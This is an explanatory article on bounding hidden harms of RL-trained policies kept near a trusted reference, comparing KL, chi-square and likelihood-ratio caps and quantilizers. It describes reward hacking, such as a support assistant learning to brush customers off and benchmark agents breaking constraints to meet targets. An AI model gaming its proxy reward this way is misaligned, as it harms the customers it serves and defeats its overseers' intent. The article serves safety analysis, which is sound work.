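# Worst-case harm guarantees for AI policies kept close to a trusted reference

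## The problem: unknown harms and a trusted reference

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions and adjusting it to make high-scoring actions more common. The score seldom captures everything people want, so a system that scores very well can also do damage that nobody thought to penalize. A common precaution is to keep the new system statistically close to a reference whose behaviour people already trust, such as human workers or a model that imitates them. People hope that harms the reference avoids will stay rare in the new system too, including harms that nobody has listed. Whether this works depends a good deal on how one measures closeness.

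Suppose a company trains an assistant to handle customer-support tickets. The assistant can pass the customer to a human colleague, fix the problem itself, or brush the customer off with stock replies until they give up. The company awards one point for closing a ticket without human help and a second point for closing it quickly. Passing the customer on earns nothing, a real fix earns one point because it takes a while, and a brush-off earns two. *AI Agents should not be used as customer service* (2026), an essay on a Bucknell University site, lists similar metrics a vendor might choose: few hand-offs to people, short handling times, or few approved refunds. Rewarding few approved refunds could teach a model which patterns of dialogue tire customers into dropping a claim.

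The essay's account of what vendors optimize is a guess, but researchers now test for the general pattern. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent under pressure to meet a performance target can do so by breaking ethical, legal or safety constraints. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the result and another that only states the target. When asked afterwards to review their own actions, models often rated them as unethical.

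### Reference, proxy and hidden cost

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. The trusted policy is called the *reference policy*, written $p$. Suppose it describes the company's human support staff, who pass on 56% of tickets, fix 42% and brush off 2%. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Human support staff can meet that standard even if they are slow, expensive and occasionally rude.

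The points are the *proxy reward*, $r$, the score that training maximizes as a stand-in for what the company wants. Proxies usually make sense in the situations their designers considered. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which average vehicle speed stands in for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but the correlation can break down once a program optimizes speed. The paper calls it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Quick closure is a similar proxy, since it is a fair sign of good service among staff who rarely brush anyone off.

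The proxy omits the *hidden cost*, $c$, which assigns each action a harm of zero or more. In the support case, let $c$ be 1 for a brushed-off customer and 0 otherwise, so that the staff incur an average of 0.02 per ticket. The company does not know $c$, only that its average under $p$ is small. The harm could instead come from another action, such as a repair that exposes another customer's data. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of work by Jessica Taylor, gives a larger example, a program told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states the assumption as an unknown cost of at least zero whose average under the reference is at most 1, where the 1 is just a choice of units.

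Requiring $c \ge 0$ leaves out unrecorded benefits, such as the reassurance a human agent gives, which an optimized system might stop providing.

Keeping a policy close to the reference also does not give it good behavior that the reference lacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic checkers, points out that a limit on KL divergence (defined below) implies few hacks only when the limit is small and the reference itself rarely hacks.

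### Measuring the distance

Training produces the *optimized policy*, $q$. Suppose it passes on 28% of tickets, fixes 63% and brushes off 9%. The *likelihood ratio* $q(a)/p(a)$ is how many times as often the optimized policy takes action $a$ as the reference does.

| Action | Proxy reward | $p$ | $q$ | $q/p$ | $\ln(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a human | 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
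| Fix the problem | 1 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| Brush off | 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 1.504 |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.46 to 0.81 points per ticket, and more customers get a real fix. But the hidden harm also rises, from 0.02 to 0.09.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the average taken under $q$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat:

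$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}=0.28(-0.693)+0.63(0.405)+0.09(1.504)\approx 0.197.$$

KL can be interpreted as a measure of evidence, as Cohen and colleagues do. If an observer watches the optimized policy act without knowing which of the two policies it is, KL is the expected amount of evidence that it is the optimized one.

*Chi-square divergence* drops the logarithm. It is the average of the ratio itself under $q$, minus one:

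$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}-1=0.14+0.945+0.405-1=0.49.$$

A *likelihood-ratio cap* sets a number $t$ and requires that no action, or set of actions, be more than $t$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The cap involves no averaging, so only the largest ratio matters. The largest ratio in the table is 4.5, so this policy passes a cap of 5 and fails a cap of 4.

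If $q$ equals $p$, both divergences are zero and every ratio is 1. If the reference gives an action zero probability, any policy that takes the action is infinitely far away by all three measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about KL. Since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, the measures also come in a fixed order:

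$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;\ln(1+\chi^2)\;\le\;\ln\left(\max_a \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right),$$

which here reads 0.197 ≤ 0.399 ≤ 1.504. A cap on the ratio therefore limits the other two. The reverse fails, and rare actions show why. Let the reference take some disastrous action once in a million tickets and the optimized policy once in a thousand, with everything else scaled down slightly to make room. The ratio is 1,000 and the chi-square divergence is about 1.0, but the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, because the logarithm shrinks 1,000 to 6.9 and the average then multiplies that by one in a thousand. By KL this policy is some thirty times closer to its reference than the support assistant is. By chi-square it is twice as far away, and by the largest ratio more than two hundred times. Most of the disagreement in this subject comes down to that example.

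### Penalties and hard limits

The usual training objective subtracts a charge for distance from the proxy reward:

$$\max_q\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}[r(a)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The KL-penalised objective is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is itself a model fitted to people's judgements of answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this KL term. For a language model, the action is a whole written answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the trainer applies the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) and adds the reward at the end.

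We can find the best policy exactly by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. The support assistant in the table is the solution for $\beta \approx 0.91$. At this $\beta$, each point of reward triples an action's weight, so the reference probabilities of 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02 become 0.56, 1.26 and 0.18. These add up to 2, so halving them gives $q$. If $\beta$ is half as large, each point multiplies the weight by nine, and the assistant brushes off 27% of customers.

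With a hard constraint, we instead maximize the proxy reward within a *divergence ball*, the set of all policies within a chosen distance (the radius) of the reference. With the rewards in the table, a KL ball of radius 0.197 nats gives exactly the same assistant as the penalty. The results differ when the reward is wrong. Suppose a scoring error gives brush-offs 20 points instead of two. Under the penalty, with $\beta$ still at 0.91, the best policy brushes off practically everyone and is 3.9 nats from the reference. Inside the ball, the share of brush-offs stays below 16%, however many points they get. A penalty alone sets no fixed limit on distance, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite distance.

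Practice has blurred the line between the two. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first RLHF work on language models chose a target KL and used a controller to raise $\beta$ when training overshot the target and lower it when training fell short. Most later recipes went back to a small fixed $\beta$. Some have dropped the KL term. Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that the Kimi models, through K3, train with no reference policy. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also cites several works that got better performance without KL regularization. Such systems may still end up near their starting point, and Lambert describes evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay close even without a penalty, but no guarantee can be derived from their objective.

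### Light and heavy tails

How much harm a small distance permits also depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a light tail. A value above 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and a value above 10 is about $4\times10^{16}$ times less likely still. In a Pareto distribution where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$ for $x \geq 1$, a value above 10 is only four times less likely than one above 5, and one draw in ten thousand exceeds 100. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes this condition as $e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)$ growing without limit as $x$ increases, for every $s>0$.

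Raising the mean of the normal distribution by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least $20^2/2 = 200$ nats, which is achieved by shifting the whole curve. Under the Pareto distribution, values above 1,000 have probability one in a million and average 2,000. Raising that probability to one in a hundred increases the mean by about 20, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of values above a million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ also increases the mean by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Using values even further out in the tail gives the same increase with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

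Kwa and colleagues prove this in general and apply it to a proxy reward whose errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL, while doing no better than the reference at what people want. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) attributes this to KL being an average, which need not grow in proportion to a shift in very rare events. The same reasoning applies to a hidden cost that is heavy-tailed under the reference, as losses from a market crash might be. A reward over a finite set of texts has a maximum, so it cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count it as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover.

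### What "worst case" means here

The company could run its assistant on 10,000 tickets and count complaints. The observed average would cover only the harms that someone thought to count, on the tickets that happened to arrive, for one trained assistant. An action with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur during the test.

A worst-case guarantee is a statement about every case that fits the assumptions. The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey. That field studies decisions under a probability distribution that is itself uncertain, often by considering all distributions within some radius of a reference and preparing for the worst of them. In the present problem the distributions in the ball are the policies that training might produce, and the loss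 is the hidden cost. If $B$ is the ball and $\kappa$ is the average cost that the reference incurs, the quantity to bound is

$$\sup_{q\in B}\;\;\sup_{c\ge 0,\;\mathbb{E}_p[c]\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_q[c],$$

that is, the largest average harm over all policies in the ball and all hidden costs consistent with the reference's record.

Let $\kappa$ be 0.02. For the single assistant in the table, average harm is then 0.01, half the staff's, if all the harm lies in hand-offs, 0.03 if it lies in faulty repairs, and 0.09 if it lies in brush-offs. The company cannot tell which of these is true, so the worst-case figure is 0.09. This is still an average over tickets, so it does not rule out a disaster on any one of them. It can also be far too high. Kuhn and colleagues note that focusing exclusively on worst cases can make robust methods overly conservative in practice, and a company that planned for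 0.09 when the truth was 0.01 would have needlessly given up useful improvement.

### Four positions

Researchers have proposed four ways to keep a policy close to the reference. Taylor caps the likelihood ratio with a quantilizer, a policy that picks at random from the reference's best-scoring actions. MIRI reports that if it draws from the top tenth, its expected harm is at most ten times the reference's, whatever the harm turns out to be. Standard RLHF practice penalizes KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing chi-square divergence instead, measured over both the situations a policy reaches over time and the actions it chooses in them. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites work in which a mixed chi-square penalty curbed over-optimization better than KL did.

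Cohen and colleagues distrust the reference itself. In practice, it is usually a model trained to predict the trusted people, rather than the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to things those people would never do, and an optimizer can raise that probability while staying close to the model. Their theorem is about KL divergence, but the model differs from the people whichever divergence is used.

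## What robust optimization proves about each ball

The worst-case quantity defined above involves two searches, one over the policies in the ball and one over the hidden costs that fit the reference's record. If the cost is fixed, searching over policies is the standard robust optimization problem, which has exact answers for all three measures of closeness. If the policy is fixed, searching over costs takes one line of algebra, and the answer is less encouraging. These results are undisputed, but people disagree about how much one may assume about a harm that nobody has listed, and each ball needs a different assumption.

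### The worst cost for a given policy

Write $L(a)=q(a)/p(a)$ for the likelihood ratio. Any average under the optimized policy is a reweighted average under the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c]=\sum_a p(a)\,L(a)\,c(a)=\mathbb{E}_p[L\,c].$$

Suppose we know only that the cost averages at most $\kappa$ under the reference. Since $L$ never exceeds its maximum, $\mathbb{E}_q[c]\le \kappa\,\max_a L(a)$. One cost reaches this limit. It is zero everywhere except at the action $a^*$ with the largest ratio, where it equals $\kappa/p(a^*)$. Therefore

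$$\sup_{c\ge 0,\;\mathbb{E}_p[c]\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[c]=\kappa\,\max_a L(a).$$

For the support assistant this is 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09, the worst-case figure found earlier.

So if we know only the mean, the largest ratio is the only feature of the policy that matters. A cap of $t$ then limits the average harm of every permitted policy to $t\kappa$. The chi-square and KL balls give no such limit. If an event has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference, a policy can multiply that probability by $1+\sqrt{\rho(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, scale down all other probabilities to compensate, and have a chi-square divergence of exactly $\rho$. With $\rho=0.49$, the support assistant's own distance, the multiplier is 71 for an event of probability one in ten thousand, 701 for one in a million and 700,001 for one in a trillion. The hidden harm could be concentrated on any of these events, so the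 worst average harm over the ball has no upper limit. KL balls allow even larger multipliers.

(Strictly, on a finite list of actions no ratio can exceed one divided by the probability of the rarest action, so a ceiling exists. For a language model it is useless. A thousand-token answer whose tokens each had probability one half would have probability around $10^{-301}$.)

To get a guarantee out of a KL or chi-square ball, then, we have to know something about the cost beyond its average.

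### The worst policy for a given cost

If the cost is fixed and we know its whole distribution under the reference, we can look for the policy in the ball that does the most harm.

Start with the cap. Let $(x)_+$ mean $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. For any threshold $\eta$ and any policy whose ratios stay at or below $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}_q[(c-\eta)_+]\;\le\;\eta+t\,\mathbb{E}_p[(c-\eta)_+].$$

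Choose $\eta$ so that the reference exceeds it with probability $1/t$. The right-hand side is then the average cost over the worst $1/t$ of the reference's outcomes, which is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A policy that samples only from those outcomes, with ratio $t$ on them and zero elsewhere, does exactly that much harm, so the bound is tight:

$$\sup_{q\,\le\,t\,p}\mathbb{E}_q[c]=\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/t}(c)=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+t\,\mathbb{E}_p[(c-\eta)_+]\right\}.$$

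Setting $\eta=0$ gives back the cruder $t\kappa$. The cost needs a finite mean and nothing more. (Conventions differ here. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, label CVaR by the share of outcomes left out, so their level 0.9 is the worst tenth.)

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes the same ball in terms of subpopulations. A distribution satisfies the cap exactly when the reference is a mixture that contains it with a weight of at least $1/t$. With $t=10$, every permitted policy makes up at least a tenth of what the human staff already do. So if the staff do something harmful one time in ten, a permitted policy may do it every time. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses this same two-outcome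 case in its proofs.

For chi-square, subtract the means first. Let $\kappa$ now be the exact mean of the cost under the reference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Since $L$ averages 1 under $p$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c]-\kappa=\mathbb{E}_p[(L-1)(c-\kappa)]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(L-1)^2]}\;\sigma=\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The cost now needs a finite variance. On a ball of radius $\rho$, the policy with $L=1+\sqrt{\rho}\,(c-\kappa)/\sigma$ reaches the bound, as long as the formula gives no negative probabilities. For a non-negative cost, $\kappa\sqrt{\rho}\le\sigma$ is enough to ensure this, and the condition is easily met when harms are rare. In other cases the true worst case can be somewhat lower than the bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove conversely that chi-square divergence is the largest value, over all bounded functions, of the squared shift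 in the mean divided by the variance under the reference. The inequality would therefore fail for some costs if chi-square divergence were replaced by any smaller number.

The KL bound comes from comparing $q$ with a tilted copy of the reference. For any $s>0$ let $p_s(a)=p(a)\,e^{s\,c(a)}/Z_s$, where $Z_s=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{sc}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_s)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{p_s}{p}\right]=s\,\mathbb{E}_q[c]-\ln Z_s .$$

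KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the second term on the left gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c]\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{sc}]}{s}\qquad\text{for every } s>0.$$

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The best choice of $s$ gives the worst case over the ball, and the tilted policy $p_s$ whose KL divergence equals the radius attains it. That policy has the same form as the solution of RLHF's KL-penalized training objective, with harm in place of the reward and $s$ in place of $1/\beta$, so it is the policy RLHF would produce if people rewarded harm.

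The worst case over a KL ball is finite only if the cost has an exponential moment, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{sc}]$ is finite for some positive $s$. Heavy-tailed costs have none, so their worst case is infinite at any positive radius, as in the earlier Pareto example. *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls this a major drawback of KL and reports that Glasserman and Xu proposed a family of polynomial divergences for heavy-tailed references. KL is a limiting case of that family.

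In the support example, suppose the company knows that no ticket can do more than one unit of harm and that the staff average 0.02. The standard deviation is then at most $\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}=0.14$, and $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{sc}]$ is at most $0.98+0.02\,e^s$. The assistant's largest ratio of 4.5 guarantees an average harm of at most 0.09. Its chi-square divergence of 0.49 guarantees at most 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.118, and its KL divergence of 0.197 nats guarantees at most 0.157. If brush-offs are the harm, the actual average is 0.09. All three guarantees are usable for a harm this common with a known maximum.

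### One formula behind the three

All three balls are defined by bounding an *f-divergence*, which is the average under $p$ of $f(L)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(x)=x\ln x-x+1$ gives KL, and $f(x)=(x-1)^2$ gives chi-square. A cap corresponds to an $f$ that is zero up to $t$ and infinite beyond it.

Define the conjugate of $f$ as $f^*(s)=\sup_{x\ge0}\{sx-f(x)\}$. By this definition $sx\le f(x)+f^*(s)$ for every $x$ and $s$. Put $x=L$ and $s=(c-\eta)/\lambda$, multiply through by $\lambda>0$ and average under $p$. For any policy within radius $\rho$, this gives

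$$\mathbb{E}_q[c]\;\le\;\eta+\lambda\rho+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{c-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

The inequality holds for every $\eta$ and every positive $\lambda$, so we can minimize the bound over both. Kuhn and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the worst case whenever the radius is positive and $f$ is continuous at 1. We can therefore replace a search over every possible policy, which for a language model means every distribution over possible answers, with a search over two numbers, and the average in the bound involves only the reference.

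The conjugates also explain the different assumptions. For the cap, $f^*(s)=t\,(s)_+$ grows linearly, so a finite mean is enough. For chi-square, $f^*(s)=s+s^2/4$ for $s$ above −2, so the variance must be finite. For KL, $f^*(s)=e^s-1$, which grows exponentially. The more gently $f$ penalizes large ratios, the faster its conjugate grows, and the stronger the assumption we need about extreme harms.

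There are also balls in between. The *Rényi divergence* of order $k$ is $\frac{1}{k-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_p[L^k]$. It approaches KL divergence as $k$ approaches 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at $k=2$, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as $k$ grows without limit. Duchi and Namkoong work with the Cressie–Read family, which describes the same balls on a different scale of radius. If the Rényi radius is $\ln t$, their result becomes

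$$\sup_q\,\mathbb{E}_q[c]=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\Big(t\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[(c-\eta)_+^{\,k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}\right\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

With $k_*=1$ this is the CVaR formula, and with $k_*=2$ it is the exact worst case for a chi-square ball of radius $t-1$. For the worst case to be finite, the harm must have a finite fifth moment at order 1.25 and a finite eleventh moment at order 1.1. At KL (order 1), even finite moments of every order are not enough. A lognormal harm has them but has no finite exponential moment, so its worst case is infinite over every KL ball of positive radius.

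Duchi and Namkoong also point out that the worst case over any f-divergence ball is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs. Each CVaR is the average harm in the worst subpopulation of a given size, and the mixture assigns weights to the different sizes. A cap fixes the smallest size in advance. Under KL or chi-square, the mixture can include arbitrarily small subpopulations if their weights are small enough.

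The direction of a divergence matters too. KL as used here averages over what the optimized policy does. Reversed KL, which averages $\ln(p/q)$ over what the reference does, hardly restricts new behaviour. A policy could spend 90% of its time on actions the reference never takes and have a reversed KL divergence of only $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Kuhn and colleagues trace the difference to how $f$ grows. If $f$ eventually rises no faster than a straight line, as it does for reversed KL and total variation distance, the ball contains policies that do things the reference never does. The worst case then depends on the greatest harm any action could cause.

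Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, borrow from finance the idea of a coherent risk measure, which satisfies four conditions, including that doubling every loss doubles the risk. They explain that these measures are exactly the worst-case averages over closed convex sets of distributions, so every ball here gives one. Replacing the ball with a penalty breaks the doubling property. With a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence from the reference, the worst penalized harm is $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{c/\beta}]$. If the harm is normally distributed, this equals the mean plus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, and doubling the harm quadruples the second term because the worst policy also moves further from the reference. The scoring error in the support example arose in the same way, when a larger reward overwhelmed a fixed penalty.

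### How the balls fit inside one another

The balls are nested because the three measures come in a fixed order. If no ratio exceeds $t$, the average ratio under $q$ is at most $t$, so the chi-square divergence is at most $t-1$ and the KL divergence is at most $\ln t$.

*On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) states the inequality between KL and chi-square. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) derives the full ordering of the cap, chi-square and KL from the fact that Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises. So the policies under a cap of 10 lie within a chi-square ball of radius 9, and that ball lies within a KL ball of radius 2.30 nats.

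None of these radii can be smaller, because a quantilizer that samples from one tenth of the reference's behaviour is on the edge of all three balls. It has a ratio of exactly 10 on everything it does, a chi-square divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The radii 10, 9 and 2.30 are therefore natural to compare, although a designer choosing a KL budget for other reasons might not choose 2.30.

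How much the choice of ball matters depends on how harm is distributed under the reference. The table gives the worst average harm in each ball for three such distributions. The normal row assumes a mean far enough above zero that negative values hardly occur.

| Harm under the reference | Cap 10 | Chi-square 9 | KL 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean $m$, standard deviation $\sigma$ | $m+1.75\,\sigma$ | $m+1.87\,\sigma$ | $m+2.15\,\sigma$ |
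| Pareto, chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, mean 1.5 | 3.23 | 4.07 | infinite |
| Pareto, chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$, mean 2 | 6.32 | infinite | infinite |

The KL entry in the first row follows from a result presented by Kuhn and colleagues. For a normally distributed harm and a radius of $r$ nats, the worst case is the mean plus $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$. For a harm like that, a designer could reasonably pick whichever measure is easiest to compute. For the other two harms, the choice of measure determines whether there is any guarantee. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that every KL, chi-square or Cressie–Read ball around a reference with a power-law tail contains distributions with strictly heavier tails, however small the radius. A likelihood-ratio cap avoids this because multiplying every tail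 probability by at most 10 leaves the power law unchanged.

### A harm with probability one in a million

Infinite harms are a mathematical convenience, so suppose instead that the harm has a fixed size. Let the hidden cost be 1 for one disastrous action and 0 for every other action, and let the reference take the disastrous action with probability $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. A policy's average harm is then the probability $x$ that it takes the disastrous action.

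In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021), the worst distribution for a problem like this has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of the bad event by one number and the probability of everything else by another. That leaves a single equation to solve for $x$:

$$\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon}\right)+(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-x}{1-\varepsilon}\right)=\rho .$$

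Under a cap of 10 no equation is needed. The largest permitted probability is $10\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, or 0.001%.

For chi-square the left-hand side simplifies to $(x-\varepsilon)^2/\big(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big)$. Setting it equal to 9 gives

$$x=\varepsilon+3\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\approx 0.000001+0.003=0.003001,$$

or 0.3%. The ratio on the disaster is about 3,001.

For KL the equation is

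$$x\ln\frac{x}{\varepsilon}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-\varepsilon}=\ln 10\approx 2.303,$$

which has no closed-form solution. Trying $x=0.2$ gives 2.441 − 0.179 = 2.262, slightly too little. At $x=0.2032$ the two sides agree to three decimal places. The worst policy in the KL ball therefore causes the disaster 20% of the time, about 203,000 times as often as the reference.

Repeating the calculation with a more common and a rarer disaster gives:

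| Probability under the reference | Cap 10 | Chi-square 9 | KL 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0095% | 13% |

If the reference's probability of harm, $\varepsilon$, falls by a factor of 1,000, the capped policy's worst-case probability of harm falls by the same factor. Under chi-square it falls by a factor of only about 32, the square root of 1,000. Under KL it barely falls, because it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Birghila and colleagues derive these rates in general. The square root also explains the infinite chi-square entry in the earlier table. A tail of $1/x^2$ under the reference can become, at each large $x$, a tail of about $3/x$, and a distribution with that tail has no finite mean.

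These figures describe the worst policy in each ball. An optimizer reaches that policy only if the proxy reward ranks the disastrous action above all others and the optimizer uses its entire divergence budget on that action. Whether real proxies lead to this is a separate question, but a KL budget of 2.30 nats does not by itself rule out a 20% chance of something the reference does one time in a million.

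### What the reference's record has to supply

The calculations so far assume that the cost's distribution under the reference is known. In practice people would estimate it from a record of past behaviour, which, like the 10,000-ticket test described earlier, probably misses the rarest harms. For a finite batch of data, Futami and Fujisawa define each ball as a set of reweightings of the recorded cases, with weights that average 1 and a limit on how uneven they may be. If no recorded case is harmful, reweighting cannot add harm, so the estimated worst case is zero under all three measures.

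A more careful company would use a statistical upper limit. If 10,000 independent tickets contain no disaster, the probability of a disaster per ticket is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. With that limit, the three bounds give a worst case of 0.3% under the cap, 5.2% under chi-square and 36% under KL.

Even when the harm appears in the records, the estimate tends to be too low. For a harm of size at most $B$ and $n$ records, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* constructs cases where the average shortfall is at least of order $B\sqrt{(t-1)/n}$ for a cap of $t$ and $B\sqrt{\rho/n}$ for a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$. The two bounds are of the same order at matched radii.

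Balls closer to KL require more data. Duchi and Namkoong show that the gap between the worst case of a decision chosen from data and the best attainable worst case shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for orders of 2 and above but like $n^{-1/k_*}$ for orders between 1 and 2, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the gap takes about four times as many records at order 2 and about 32 times as many at order 1.25.

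The problem is worse for a hidden cost, because nobody has labelled the harm in the record. The harm's mean, variance and exponential moment are therefore all assumptions. The assumption about the mean is the easiest to defend. People already live with the reference's behaviour, which gives some reason to think its average harm is tolerable. Their experience is much weaker evidence of how the harm is divided between many small incidents and a few enormous ones.

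Assuming that no single action does more than $M$ units of harm makes the bounds for all three balls finite, but $M$ is hard to know for an unlisted harm. The cap's bound of $t\kappa$ does not depend on $M$. The chi-square bound becomes $\kappa+\sqrt{\rho\,\kappa\,(M-\kappa)}$, which grows like the square root of $M$, and the KL bound grows almost in proportion to $M$. Suppose the staff cause 0.02 units of harm per ticket on average and the greatest possible harm is a million times that, or 20,000 units. The bound on average harm is then 0.2 units per ticket under a cap of 10, about 60 under a chi-square radius of 9, and about 4,060 under a KL radius of 2.30 nats.

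The table below collects the bounds, with $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ standing for the mean and standard deviation of the hidden cost under the reference.

| Ball | What one must know about the cost under the reference | Bound on average harm | Worst probability of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cap $t$ | Its mean | $t\kappa$, or $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/t}(c)$ if the worst $1/t$ of outcomes is known | 0.001% at $t=10$ |
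| Chi-square radius $\rho$ | Its mean and variance | $\kappa+\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$ | 0.3% at $\rho=9$ |
| KL radius $r$ | An exponential moment, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{sc}]$ for some $s>0$ | $\min_{s>0}\,\big(r+\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{sc}]\big)/s$ | 20% at $r=2.30$ nats |

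## The case for capping likelihood ratios

If all we know about the hidden cost is its mean under the reference, $\kappa$, then guaranteeing that average harm stays within $t\kappa$ requires keeping every likelihood ratio at or below $t$. Any ball of policies that allows a larger ratio contains a policy that exceeds the limit for some hidden cost, and any ball smaller than the set defined by this cap excludes policies that meet the limit.

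A cap still leaves many policies to choose from. Taylor proved in 2015 that none of them earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer.

### How a quantilizer works

Rank the actions by proxy reward, best first. Work down the list until the actions covered account for a fraction $1/t$ of the reference's probability, then pick among them at random in the reference's own proportions. If $M$ is the proxy reward at the cut-off, the quantilizer's probabilities are

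$$q_t(a)=\begin{cases}t\,p(a)&\text{if } r(a)>M\\ \text{the remainder}&\text{if } r(a)=M\\ 0&\text{if } r(a)<M.\end{cases}$$

Taylor labels quantilizers by the fraction kept, so a 0.1-quantilizer has $t=10$. With $t=1$, the quantilizer is the reference. As $t$ grows, it approaches a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action the reference ever takes.

At the support desk, brush-offs have the highest proxy reward. The staff use them on 2% of tickets, so the quantilizer with $t=2$ uses them on 4%. Fixes have the next-highest reward and go from 42% to 84%. Hand-offs get the remaining 12%. The table compares this policy with some others. A policy's worst-case harm is 0.02 times its largest likelihood ratio.

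| Policy | Pass on | Fix | Brush off | Proxy reward | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 56% | 42% | 2% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| KL-penalized assistant, $\beta\approx0.91$ | 28% | 63% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Quantilizer, $t=2$ | 12% | 84% | 4% | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Quantilizer, $t=4.5$ | 0% | 91% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Pure maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

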